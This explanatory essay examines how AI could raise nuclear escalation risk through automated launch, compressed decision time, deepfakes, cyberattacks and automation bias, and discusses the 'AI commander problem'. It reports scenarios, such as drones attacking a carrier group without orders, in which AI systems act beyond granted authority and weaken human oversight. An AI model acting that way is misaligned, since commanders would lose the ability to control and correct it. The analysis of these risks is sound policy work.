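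The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a response even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. In most accounts, officers switched it on during a crisis. If its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that transmitted the order to launch. A few people therefore remained in the launch chain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that experts still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

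Perimeter could have made a Soviet leader more willing to wait and find out whether a warning was true, because he could be sure of retaliation even if he waited. But if its sensors had mistaken something else for a nuclear attack while Moscow was out of contact, a few officers would have had the authority to launch and a false reason to do so.

Present-day AI would add a problem that Perimeter did not have, because machine-learning programs learn from examples. Some researchers think that militaries will never have enough reliable images of nuclear targets, such as mobile missile launchers, to train a program to choose them. Russia has taken a different step towards automation with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. It would have no crew to make a judgement on the spot if something went wrong. The United States made the opposite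 choice for its B-21 bomber. The general in charge of US bombers and land-based missiles said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board, especially because the B-21 would carry nuclear weapons.

### Less time to decide

Even if humans still make the decision, AI can give them less time to make it. Horowitz describes how this could begin in a conventional war. If AI lets an enemy find and strike targets faster, a government may fear losing its leaders or its nuclear forces before it can respond. It may then adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It may also give lower-ranking commanders advance permission to launch. Both policies make inadvertent escalation more likely, because leaders have less chance to discover that their information is wrong.

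A government may also rush its decisions merely because it believes its rival's AI can outpace it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), shorter timelines weaken the ordinary checks on a decision because fewer officials take part and they have less time to compare sources. A government that pauses to verify a report may worry that its rival will see the pause as weakness.

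The automated systems of two armed forces could react to each other faster than people can intervene, an extreme scenario sometimes called a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. A large automated sale of share futures set off rapid trading among other programs, and the Dow Jones index fell about nine per cent from its opening level, much of it within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Similarly, one side's drone might switch on a targeting radar, the other side's software might jam it, and the drone might treat the jamming as an attack and open fire.

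The comparison overstates the danger in one way and understates it in another. Trading programs had authority to trade, but no known AI has authority to launch nuclear weapons. Lin explains that in every known system, a national leader gives the order and people pass it down a chain of command. Machines could fight the opening minutes of a conventional battle, but a nuclear strike would still need human decisions. However, no outside authority can pause a war between two states or cancel a missile strike, whereas an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the market's fall, and exchanges later cancelled trades made at absurd prices.

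In Lin's example of how such a clash could turn nuclear, an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks destroys satellites that serve both the conventional and nuclear forces of the enemy. The machines create the crisis in seconds, and human leaders then have to decide whether a nuclear attack is coming.

### AI in the systems around nuclear forces

Nuclear forces rely on many non-nuclear systems, including power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that move warheads. If an AI running one of these systems fails, the failure could spread to the nuclear forces. For example, software that manages a power grid might cut the electricity to a command centre during a crisis. Staff there would have to decide whether the cause was a fault or an attack. The outage could lead to inadvertent escalation if a leader mistook it for an attack, or to accidental escalation if it disabled a safeguard.

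In the SIPRI study, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus on AI outside nuclear systems because nuclear and conventional forces are so often entangled. Russia's Iskander launchers, for example, can fire missiles with either type of warhead. An AI that plans conventional strikes might recommend destroying an Iskander battery that has been firing on a city. Russia might see the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A rule that kept AI out of nuclear command would not prevent this.

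Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish between predictions based on physics and predictions about intentions. AI may be very good at calculating where a missile will land, because its path follows known laws. It is less reliable at judging intentions, which are often what matters in a nuclear crisis. When an enemy moves its launchers, for example, an exercise, a bluff and preparation for war can look identical.

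No known nuclear alert has begun with an AI failing in a civilian or conventional system. The evidence that one could is mostly reasoning about how systems connect.

### Corrupted information

Even a careful leader can make the wrong decision if the information is false. AI makes it easier to forge videos, recordings and documents, and it could produce so many conflicting reports that officials struggle to tell which are true. This can lead to inadvertent escalation. Forgery is also the easiest way for a third party to start a war between two others, because it requires no access to anyone's weapons.

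The analyst Erin Dumbacher fears that a deepfake better than those made so far could convince the leader of a nuclear state that a first strike was coming, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another deepfake showed President Putin announcing full mobilisation.

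Neither of these forgeries caused a military response. To start a nuclear war, a forged video would have to fool officials who can compare it with satellite images, intercepted messages and the rival government's denials. That would be hard if the officials had a day to check the video, but much easier if they had only ten minutes.

False information weakens the most popular safeguard, keeping a human in charge. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, raised this concern in discussions that led to a study by NTI (2025). They thought human control might be necessary but insufficient if AI made the information behind nuclear decisions unreliable.

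### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

AI could help an attacker break into early-warning computers, communication links or launch systems. In the worst case, the intruder would cause an unauthorised launch, feed in a false warning or stop a genuine order from getting through. A state might do this before a first strike, or a third party might do it to provoke a war.

An intrusion could also be dangerous without damaging anything. Suppose one state breaks into a rival's command network only to spy on it. The rival discovers the intruder during a crisis and can't tell whether the intruder wants to read messages or disable its missiles. Identifying the intruder takes time, and the rival might blame the wrong country. If the rival expects to lose control of its weapons, it has a reason to use them early.

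In 2023, Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. AISI's Zero Energy tests showed that the technical obstacle has since become smaller. But operators of nuclear command networks isolate important parts from the internet and watch for intruders, which nobody did in those tests. The same abilities can also help defenders, and the Pentagon is using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, according to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

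### Fear of a first strike

The last of the six routes is that AI could weaken strategic stability. A state whose AI can find submarines and mobile missiles might be tempted to strike first, or its rival might strike first out of fear. An autonomous drone that loiters near a submarine base could create the same fear even if its only task is to watch. States might also accept unsafe AI because they fear falling behind.

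This danger grows as the AI gets better at its job, so more reliable software would not remove it. This is also the main route to intentional escalation.

American policy gives rivals some reason to worry. The Pentagon uses the phrase "left of launch" for operations that stop a missile before it leaves the ground. The New Republic reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable to prevent it. A false prediction could therefore prompt a pre-emptive attack on a rival's missiles.

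Ukraine's war with Russia is a partial test of whether attacks on nuclear forces lead to nuclear war. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its revised 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. An attack on part of a nuclear force therefore need not start a nuclear war, but it can persuade a state to widen the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons.

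### A false alarm and some arithmetic

According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that five American missiles were on their way, and Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. He later explained that an American first strike would hardly consist of so few missiles.

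Oko did not use machine learning, so the case shows only that automated warnings can be wrong and that a sceptical person can catch the error. In another false alarm, in November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake required someone who could consider information other than the sensor data.

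Better training would not easily solve this, because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. As Horowitz notes, engineers would have to train warning software on simulations. The 1979 tape was itself a simulation, so software trained on similar material would have learned to classify it as a clear example of an attack.

The risk of war from a false alarm depends on how often false alarms occur and how often human checks miss them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has one serious false alarm every five years (0.2 a year), that human checks miss one in every hundred, and that every miss leads to war. The risk of war is then 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding war for 30 years is 0.998³⁰, or about 94 per cent, so the risk over the whole period is about 6 per cent.

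| Invented case | False alarms a year | Chance that human checks fail | Risk of war over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 1% | about 6% |
| Haste or trust in the machine weakens the checks | 0.2 | 5% | about 26% |
| AI halves the false alarms but also weakens the checks | 0.1 | 5% | about 14% |
| AI halves the false alarms and the checks stay as good | 0.1 | 1% | about 3% |

In these examples, AI that halves the number of false alarms makes war less likely only if the checks fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Replacing a program with a more accurate one can therefore still increase the risk.

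The two numbers may also be connected. Operators will doubt an alarm from a system that has been wrong every few months, but they have good reason to believe one from a system that has been right for 20 years, which makes its rare mistakes more dangerous. The arithmetic leaves this out. It also assumes that alarms are independent, but a real crisis could bring several at once to people who already expect an attack.

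### The case that AI could make nuclear war less likely

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Military organisations want their weapons to work, and leaders want to control when a war escalates. A program that might start a nuclear war by mistake would serve neither purpose. Fear of this kind of failure already slows the adoption of AI in the American armed forces, which test their systems strictly before using them.

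AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and that analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the launch and work out where the missile is heading. If AI cuts those 12 minutes to five, the leader has 25 minutes instead of 18 to consult advisers, call the other government or wait for a second sensor. Horowitz argues that the extra time could let leaders think more slowly and carefully, and reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning.

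Tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that software might avoid, and a program that compares several sensors could reject a false signal before it alarms anyone. AI could also help keep dangerous people away from nuclear weapons. The United States continuously checks the people who work with these weapons for problems such as drug use, debt or criminal conduct. Lin suggests that AI could search the results of these checks and flag cases for human review, and verify people's identities at the door from patterns such as the way they walk.

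Some supporters would use AI to inform strategy. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate. Uncrewed vehicles that could stay at sea or in the air for months might also help a country with a small arsenal, because an enemy would find it harder to destroy them all and the country would have less reason to fire early.

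These benefits are plausible but not guaranteed. The seven minutes saved by faster detection help only if the government uses them to think. It might instead plan for a faster launch, especially if its rival has gained seven minutes as well. The claim that armed forces are cautious is also stronger for some countries than for others, and Horowitz admits that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception. Garcia expects AI in early-warning systems to make false alarms more likely, while Horowitz thinks good software could make them easier to detect, and there is no public data yet that can settle the disagreement.

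Horowitz suggests that whether people trust AI too much or too little may change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it more than it deserves, and this is when AI is most likely to cause a disaster. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a correct program that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. This is hard to apply to nuclear war because people learn from frequent feedback, and serious nuclear alarms are rare. A single failure could also be so destructive that nobody has a chance to learn from it.

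### Which uses are worth the risk?

Lin judges uses of AI with nuclear weapons case by case. The debate is about uses that fall between completing words in a report about missiles, which is harmless, and deciding to fire them, which is absurd. Lin proposes six tests for a particular use, and the more of them it passes, the safer it is likely to be. The table applies the tests to one use that Lin favours and one that he treats with caution.

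| Lin's test | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Are mistakes cheap? | Yes, usually a wasted part or a delay | No, a mistake could start a war |
| Do businesses pursue something similar? | Yes, in aircraft maintenance | Only parts of the task, such as image recognition |
| Do people have time to review the output? | Yes, days or weeks | Minutes |
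| Can users check the output against known facts? | Yes, by inspecting the part | Hardly, since no large attack has ever occurred |
| Can the rest of the system work without the AI? | Yes, engineers can return to fixed schedules | Only if the old methods and trained staff remain |
| Can people limit the damage if it fails? | Yes | Not after a launch, unless the missiles can be disabled in flight |

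The tests are useful because they separate AI that supports a decision from AI that people can't realistically question. They also show a weakness in promises to keep a "human in the loop". Lin imagines a fully automated chain that collects data from satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. The president still decides, so the promise is kept, but has no other information to judge the recommendation by.

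Lin's list is incomplete because it examines one use at a time, while several of the dangers Maas and colleagues describe come from connections between systems. A maintenance program could pass all six tests and still give an intruder a way into a missile base's computers. The list also includes little about how a rival will react. AI that tracks enemy submarines could be easy to test and switch off, yet still frighten the enemy into firing first.

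### What nuclear states have installed

Much of this discussion is about possible uses of AI rather than known ones. In 2025, Lin found no public information about how any country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

More is now known about the United States, though mostly in general terms. It is replacing or modernising nearly all its nuclear forces, for at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. AI already helps maintain the warhead stockpile and is used in some parts of the command system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, describes AI as starting to "creep into" command and early warning. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses are "taking a back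 seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Chinese work on military AI did not appear to focus on automated launch when Maas and colleagues reviewed it in 2023. Russia inherited Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, though Horowitz notes disagreement about how close Poseidon is to deployment. Much less is known about the other nuclear states. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* nevertheless describes machine learning as increasingly part of nuclear command systems, despite broad agreement that humans should stay in control.

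Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch. This agreement makes automated launch, the first of the six routes, the least likely in the near term, but it has little effect on cyberattacks, forged evidence or AI in conventional forces.

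### Why the risk differs between countries

The same warning program could be far more dangerous in one country than in another, mainly because countries differ in force posture, meaning how they deploy their weapons and plan to use them. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a false alarm could lead to war before anyone discovers the error. France has no policy of launch on warning. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. In the invented example above, a country that always waited for a nuclear explosion before responding would face almost no risk from false alarms, whatever software it used. Lin points out that giving up missiles in fixed silos would have a similar effect, because a country doesn't need to fire quickly if the enemy can't destroy its weapons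 on the ground.

The risk also depends on geography and political rules. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive quickly, leaving little time to check a warning. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI suggests that requiring several people to approve important steps could catch both technical faults and misplaced trust in AI.

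Old equipment is another source of risk. A new AI program may depend on data from an old computer that the program's designers barely understand, and a small incompatibility could cause an error that neither system would make alone. Replacing the old computer removes that problem but may also remove protections, such as few connections to other networks. The American modernisation programme could therefore make the system safer, but it also creates many opportunities to add AI before engineers have tested how the parts work together.

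A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has more reason to take chances with automation. Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan could be tempted to do so, while states with secure forces can keep slower, human procedures. The countries with the strongest motive to automate may therefore be among those with the least money to test the automated systems. Weak protection against cyberattacks adds to the danger, because an insecure government is more likely to interpret an intrusion as the start of a war.

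Finally, governments that talk to each other are more likely to correct a mistake. A leader who sees a warning can use a hotline to ask the other side about it, but this helps only if the two governments trust the line enough to believe the answer. Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Some contact already takes place outside formal negotiations. Diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states attended a two-day SIPRI workshop in Stockholm, where they worked through three scenarios in which military AI could contribute to nuclear escalation.

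## Can an AI that advises commanders end up making their decisions?

Promises of human control over nuclear weapons usually cover the order to launch, but seldom the smaller decisions that lead up to it, such as whether an approaching ship is a threat or which base to bomb in response. James Johnson thinks AI could come to make these decisions in practice while officers keep the formal authority. He named this danger in *The AI Commander Problem* (2023) and returned to it in a book, *The AI Commander*.

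The argument is that an AI adviser's predictions in effect become the commander's decisions. The AI might predict, for example, that a certain vehicle is a missile launcher. Because battles move fast and the software is usually right, the commander approves its proposals with little checking. Some of these decisions concern a single ship or radar but change the course of the war, so the AI helps to set strategy although nobody gave it that authority.

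An AI that advises commanders could end up making their decisions even if it had no goals of its own and was bad at strategy, because officers can follow poor advice as readily as good advice. Johnson expects AI to be a poor strategist.

### Boyd's loop

Johnson builds on the work of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a cycle of four steps, the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a response and carries it out. The enemy reacts, and the loop begins again.

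Armed forces often conclude that the side that moves through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster wins. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reports that the Pentagon has proposed using AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. Researchers writing in China's military newspaper expect AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons. Johnson thinks both neglect "orient", the step that mattered most to John Boyd, who devised the loop.

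Orientation means making sense of what one sees. It draws on experience, culture and knowledge of the enemy, and it affects what a commander looks for next and which options come to mind. Two officers who see the same submarine leave port may interpret it differently. One who knows that its crew trains every spring may see an exercise and wait, while one who has just read a threatening speech may see preparation for war and send a ship to follow it. Getting through the loop faster would help only the officer who has understood the situation.

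Johnson thinks machine learning is badly suited to orientation. It finds patterns in past examples, but wars rarely repeat themselves and an enemy will deliberately break the patterns. When political aims change, someone has to notice that an algorithm's task is out of date and change it. Some questions also have no answer in any data, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when a country should sue for peace.

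Johnson doubts that letting AI handle tactics, such as finding and ranking targets, while people handle strategy would contain the problem. A tactical strike can have strategic consequences if it hits, say, a radar that also serves nuclear forces. The division also breaks down under pressure, because staff who are short of time rely on the software and governments that fear falling behind encourage them to. Software that selects which reports commanders see also influences how they understand the situation before they make a decision.

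AI could also change the relationship between generals and the front line. In the 1990s, the Marine general Charles Krulak wrote about the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose choices on the spot could affect a whole campaign. Johnson fears that such leaders will have to judge the reliability of algorithms during battle. With better sensor data, senior officers may be tempted to become "tactical generals" who direct small units from far away. Junior officers would then get less practice making decisions and less opportunity to question a bad order. Petrov could dismiss the 1983 false alarm because it was his job to judge the warning himself.

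Johnson goes too far in claiming that tactical decisions "invariably" have strategic effects. Few of the 13,000 American strikes on Iran can have changed the direction of the war. The danger comes from the small number that affect an enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders or a third country.

### A fictional war over Taiwan

Writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Johnson summarizes the argument and imagines a war in 2027. The table shows where people stop taking part in the decisions.

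| Event | Who or what decides | What people no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan with fighter jets and drone swarms. | President Xi Jinping | People still make this decision. |
| Underwater drones report that an American carrier group on a routine patrol is an imminent threat. | Chinese software | No officer judges what the ships intend. |
| Chinese drones, out of contact with their commanders and low on battery, engage the carrier group. | Chinese software | No officer gives the order. |
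| The carrier launches decoys and tries to destroy the swarm, which disables its defences. | Johnson does not say whether the crew or the software decides | Possibly nothing |
| A B-21 bomber sets out to attack Yulin, the base of China's nuclear missile submarines. | The Pentagon | People decide, but they think that they are answering a deliberate Chinese attack. |
| An AI "co-pilot" picks the weapons and timing for targets on an approved list, and orders drones to jam Chinese air defences. | American software, which waits for permission to bomb | People approved the targets beforehand and no longer plan each attack. |
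| China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii. | Chinese leaders | People decide, but they think that the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear deterrent. |

People make the three gravest decisions: to invade, to bomb Yulin and to use a nuclear weapon. The AI contributes by creating a situation that neither government understands. A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would not prevent this kind of inadvertent escalation.

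The story depends on poor human choices as well as on AI. Someone in China allowed drones to attack a nuclear power's navy while out of contact, and someone in Washington decided to bomb a nuclear submarine base in reply. Washington might have responded the same way if a Chinese captain had attacked the carrier without orders. AI makes the war more likely only if the drones are quicker to attack than a captain would be, or if their attack is harder to explain afterwards. The story also ends well short of global catastrophe, since the explosion is meant to disable electronics and does not directly damage Hawaii.

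In a later article, *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson uses further Taiwan scenarios to suggest that leaders may exploit the fear of nuclear war to take military risks, believing the other side will back down. Leaders would then start the crisis out of ambition, and AI would make it harder to control.

### Why officers might stop checking

Johnson attributes the shift from advising to deciding mainly to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can cause an officer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the software raised no alarm. Stress, time pressure and large amounts of data make people more likely to defer to a machine.

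More reliable software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of research on automation bias, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

People also tend to treat machines as if they were human. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, draws on a psychological theory that people are most likely to do this when they understand humans much better than they understand the machine, when they badly need to predict what it will do, and when they lack human company. All three conditions could apply to a soldier working with an AI in combat. Designers may encourage the habit because people find humanlike machines easier to work with. A soldier may then mistake a statistical estimate for a colleague's considered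 opinion.

Finally, people may feel less responsible for a result when a machine helped produce it, and may blame the machine if things go wrong. An officer who feels less responsible has less reason to check the machine's advice.

Johnson admits that the evidence linking humanlike AI to risky behaviour or accidents in the armed forces is anecdotal. Most of the research comes from civilian life, and soldiers do not always react to technology as theorists expect. Drone pilots, for example, often form emotional bonds with the people they watch, and many suffer long-term mental health problems, although many people had predicted that pilots would treat killing like a video game.

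Accidents show that people can trust machines too much or too little. In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. The crews routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification. Telling officers to distrust software would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others.

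### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

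Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are most at risk, because they know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its faults.

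However, changing an answer could be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of who is willing to listen to AI than of who trusts it too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group.

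Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and the other group 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. They made little distinction between human and AI advisers.

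Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of excessive distrust. But many of these participants had probably given the correct answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such rounds for the cadets. That is nearly all of the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, which would total about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with advice). Random advice should have contradicted only about half of the first answers.

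The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but officers in a war might do worse. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven draws its coloured boxes on the image, so an officer may never form an independent view. The participants were not exhausted or under fire, and the advice was a simple identification rather than a long, persuasive explanation. It is also unclear whether training accounts for the difference, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways and the two surveys took place three years apart.

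### What armed forces use now

Most military decision-support systems are still in development, but several armed forces already use some in war. During the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that a team of 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A smaller team costs less and works faster, but it has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

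The time available for human review depends on the number of reviewers as well as the speed of the software. If Maven produced its reported maximum of 1,000 recommendations an hour, 20 officers would have 72 seconds for each. But US forces struck only about 340 targets a day in Iran, and 20 officers working eight-hour shifts could spend 28 minutes on each. The pace of strikes therefore does not prove that officers approved targets blindly. These figures are averages, however, and officers may have only a minute to review a mobile launcher that is about to leave, while a bridge can be left until the next day.

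Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and to search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports described operators who had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people did make the crucial decision, but they made it in advance for many targets.

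Ukraine uses the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Its forces have also reportedly moved towards letting a computer assign targets to weapons.

Rules about human review vary with the weapon and the country. American doctrine requires a person to authorise each shot by C-RAM, an automated gun that destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells, partly to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. Alliances create a harder case. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, raises the question of what standard a soldier should meet when an ally's AI recommends a target and the soldier has only seconds to authorise the strike. The soldier may know little about how the ally tested the software, but could still be held accountable for the result.

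The work all of these systems do is closer to choosing targets than to choosing a strategy. They confirm the early part of Johnson's argument, that AI can shape many tactical decisions, but they don't show that AI has steered a government's strategy.

### Three other views of AI in command

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, AI can predict rain, but a person must judge whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement, which are often scarce in war, become more valuable.

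AI can estimate the probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but the decision to attack also depends on how bad the commander judges each possible mistake to be, which is a question of values. Suppose a commander thinks that destroying a civilian lorry would be nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, attacking is better than waiting only if *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed 90 per cent. If the commander thought destroying a lorry only three times as bad, *p* would have to exceed 75 per cent.

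Johnson agrees that human judgement becomes more important as AI spreads, but doubts that judgement will remain separate from prediction. If a programmer sets the software to show only vehicles it rates above 75 per cent likely to be targets, the programmer has made a judgement about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. A commander who sees the resulting list may never learn of that judgement.

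Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, are more pessimistic about the technology. They argue that command requires abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, while machine learning uses inductive reasoning, or generalising from many examples. An inductive system might learn that troops who mass near a border usually attack. A commander who notices that a particular force has brought no field hospitals might infer that it is bluffing. Hunter and Bowen think that more data or computing power cannot turn inductive reasoning into abductive reasoning.

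*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) predicts that AI will direct human soldiers. Military planners often imagine human-machine teams as centaurs, with a human head in charge of a powerful mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke think many will instead resemble minotaurs, which have a beast's head on a human body. AI has become good at mental work such as ranking targets, while robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software that tells people which items to collect and where to find them.

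Sparrow and Henschke also explain how an AI's advice could turn into orders. Once an AI has data from many sensors and a good record, a soldier who ignores its warning may endanger the rest of the unit, so the soldier has a moral as well as a psychological reason to obey. Armies may have a duty to put AI in charge of some tasks if this prevents deaths from friendly fire. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it.

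Johnson treats deference to AI mainly as an error. A serious challenge to this view is that deference may save lives if the AI is better than a person at the task. A squad leader can learn whether to trust an AI by comparing thousands of its warnings with what happened next, but nuclear crises are too rare for commanders to do the same.

### Which objections would better AI overcome?

Some of these arguments are about technology and may go out of date. Johnson's 2022 article concerns narrow machine learning, which performs one task after training on many examples. Johnson accepts that a future general AI could complete the whole loop without people. Claims that AI fails in unfamiliar situations, or cannot reason beyond its data, therefore need retesting as models improve.

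Hunter and Bowen's claim looks much weaker in 2026. In AISI's Zero Energy test, AI models broke into the network by forming hypotheses and testing them, which is very close to abductive reasoning. This method is still harder to use in war, because a computer network responds to an experiment at once, while an enemy government may hide its intentions for years and react to being probed. Simulated crises are a more direct test of how models would command.

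Other objections concern authority and responsibility, and they would remain even if AI improved. A model might predict perfectly how many people would die in each possible battle, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths an island was worth. Voters can remove a leader who decides badly and a court can try a commander, but neither can hold an AI to account in the same way. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to a person higher in the chain of command, but that person may have known nothing about the decision.

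Better AI may make this problem more urgent. If a system outperforms officers year after year, checking its advice seems wasteful, and eventually few officers may have enough practice to check it well. The armed forces could then lose the ability to overrule the AI, even though they never decided to give it command.

### Would Johnson's remedies work?

Johnson concedes that nobody can avoid the AI commander problem completely. To reduce it, Johnson proposes that armed forces test their systems thoroughly, limit AI's authority and have people approve its decisions, write clear protocols for different situations, and keep researching safeguards.

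Testing would reduce mistakes but could also increase trust, as it did among the cadets. More trust is reasonable if the tests resemble the conditions in which officers will use the system, but dangerous if an AI passes its tests in exercises and officers then rely on it in a kind of crisis for which nobody has tested it.

Johnson's own reasoning implies that human approval is a weak remedy, because the problem is that people approve proposals without judging them. It can work only if officers have enough time, information from other sources and the freedom to say no. During exercises, an armed force could slip known false targets into the queue and measure how often officers approve them. If officers approved most of them, human approval would be little more than a formality.

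Protocols are more promising because they can address particular steps that lead to war. The Chinese drones in Johnson's scenario would not have attacked the carrier if they had been programmed to withdraw after losing contact. But an enemy could then stop a swarm by jamming its radio link, so commanders would be reluctant to accept the rule. A narrower rule might let drones finish an attack a person had already ordered but forbid them to start one against a new opponent.

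Governments could also require senior approval for any strike that might affect nuclear forces, however minor the target looked. This would let AI help with most tactical decisions and reserve human attention for the most dangerous ones. The rule would be hard to apply to weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as Russia's Iskander launchers.

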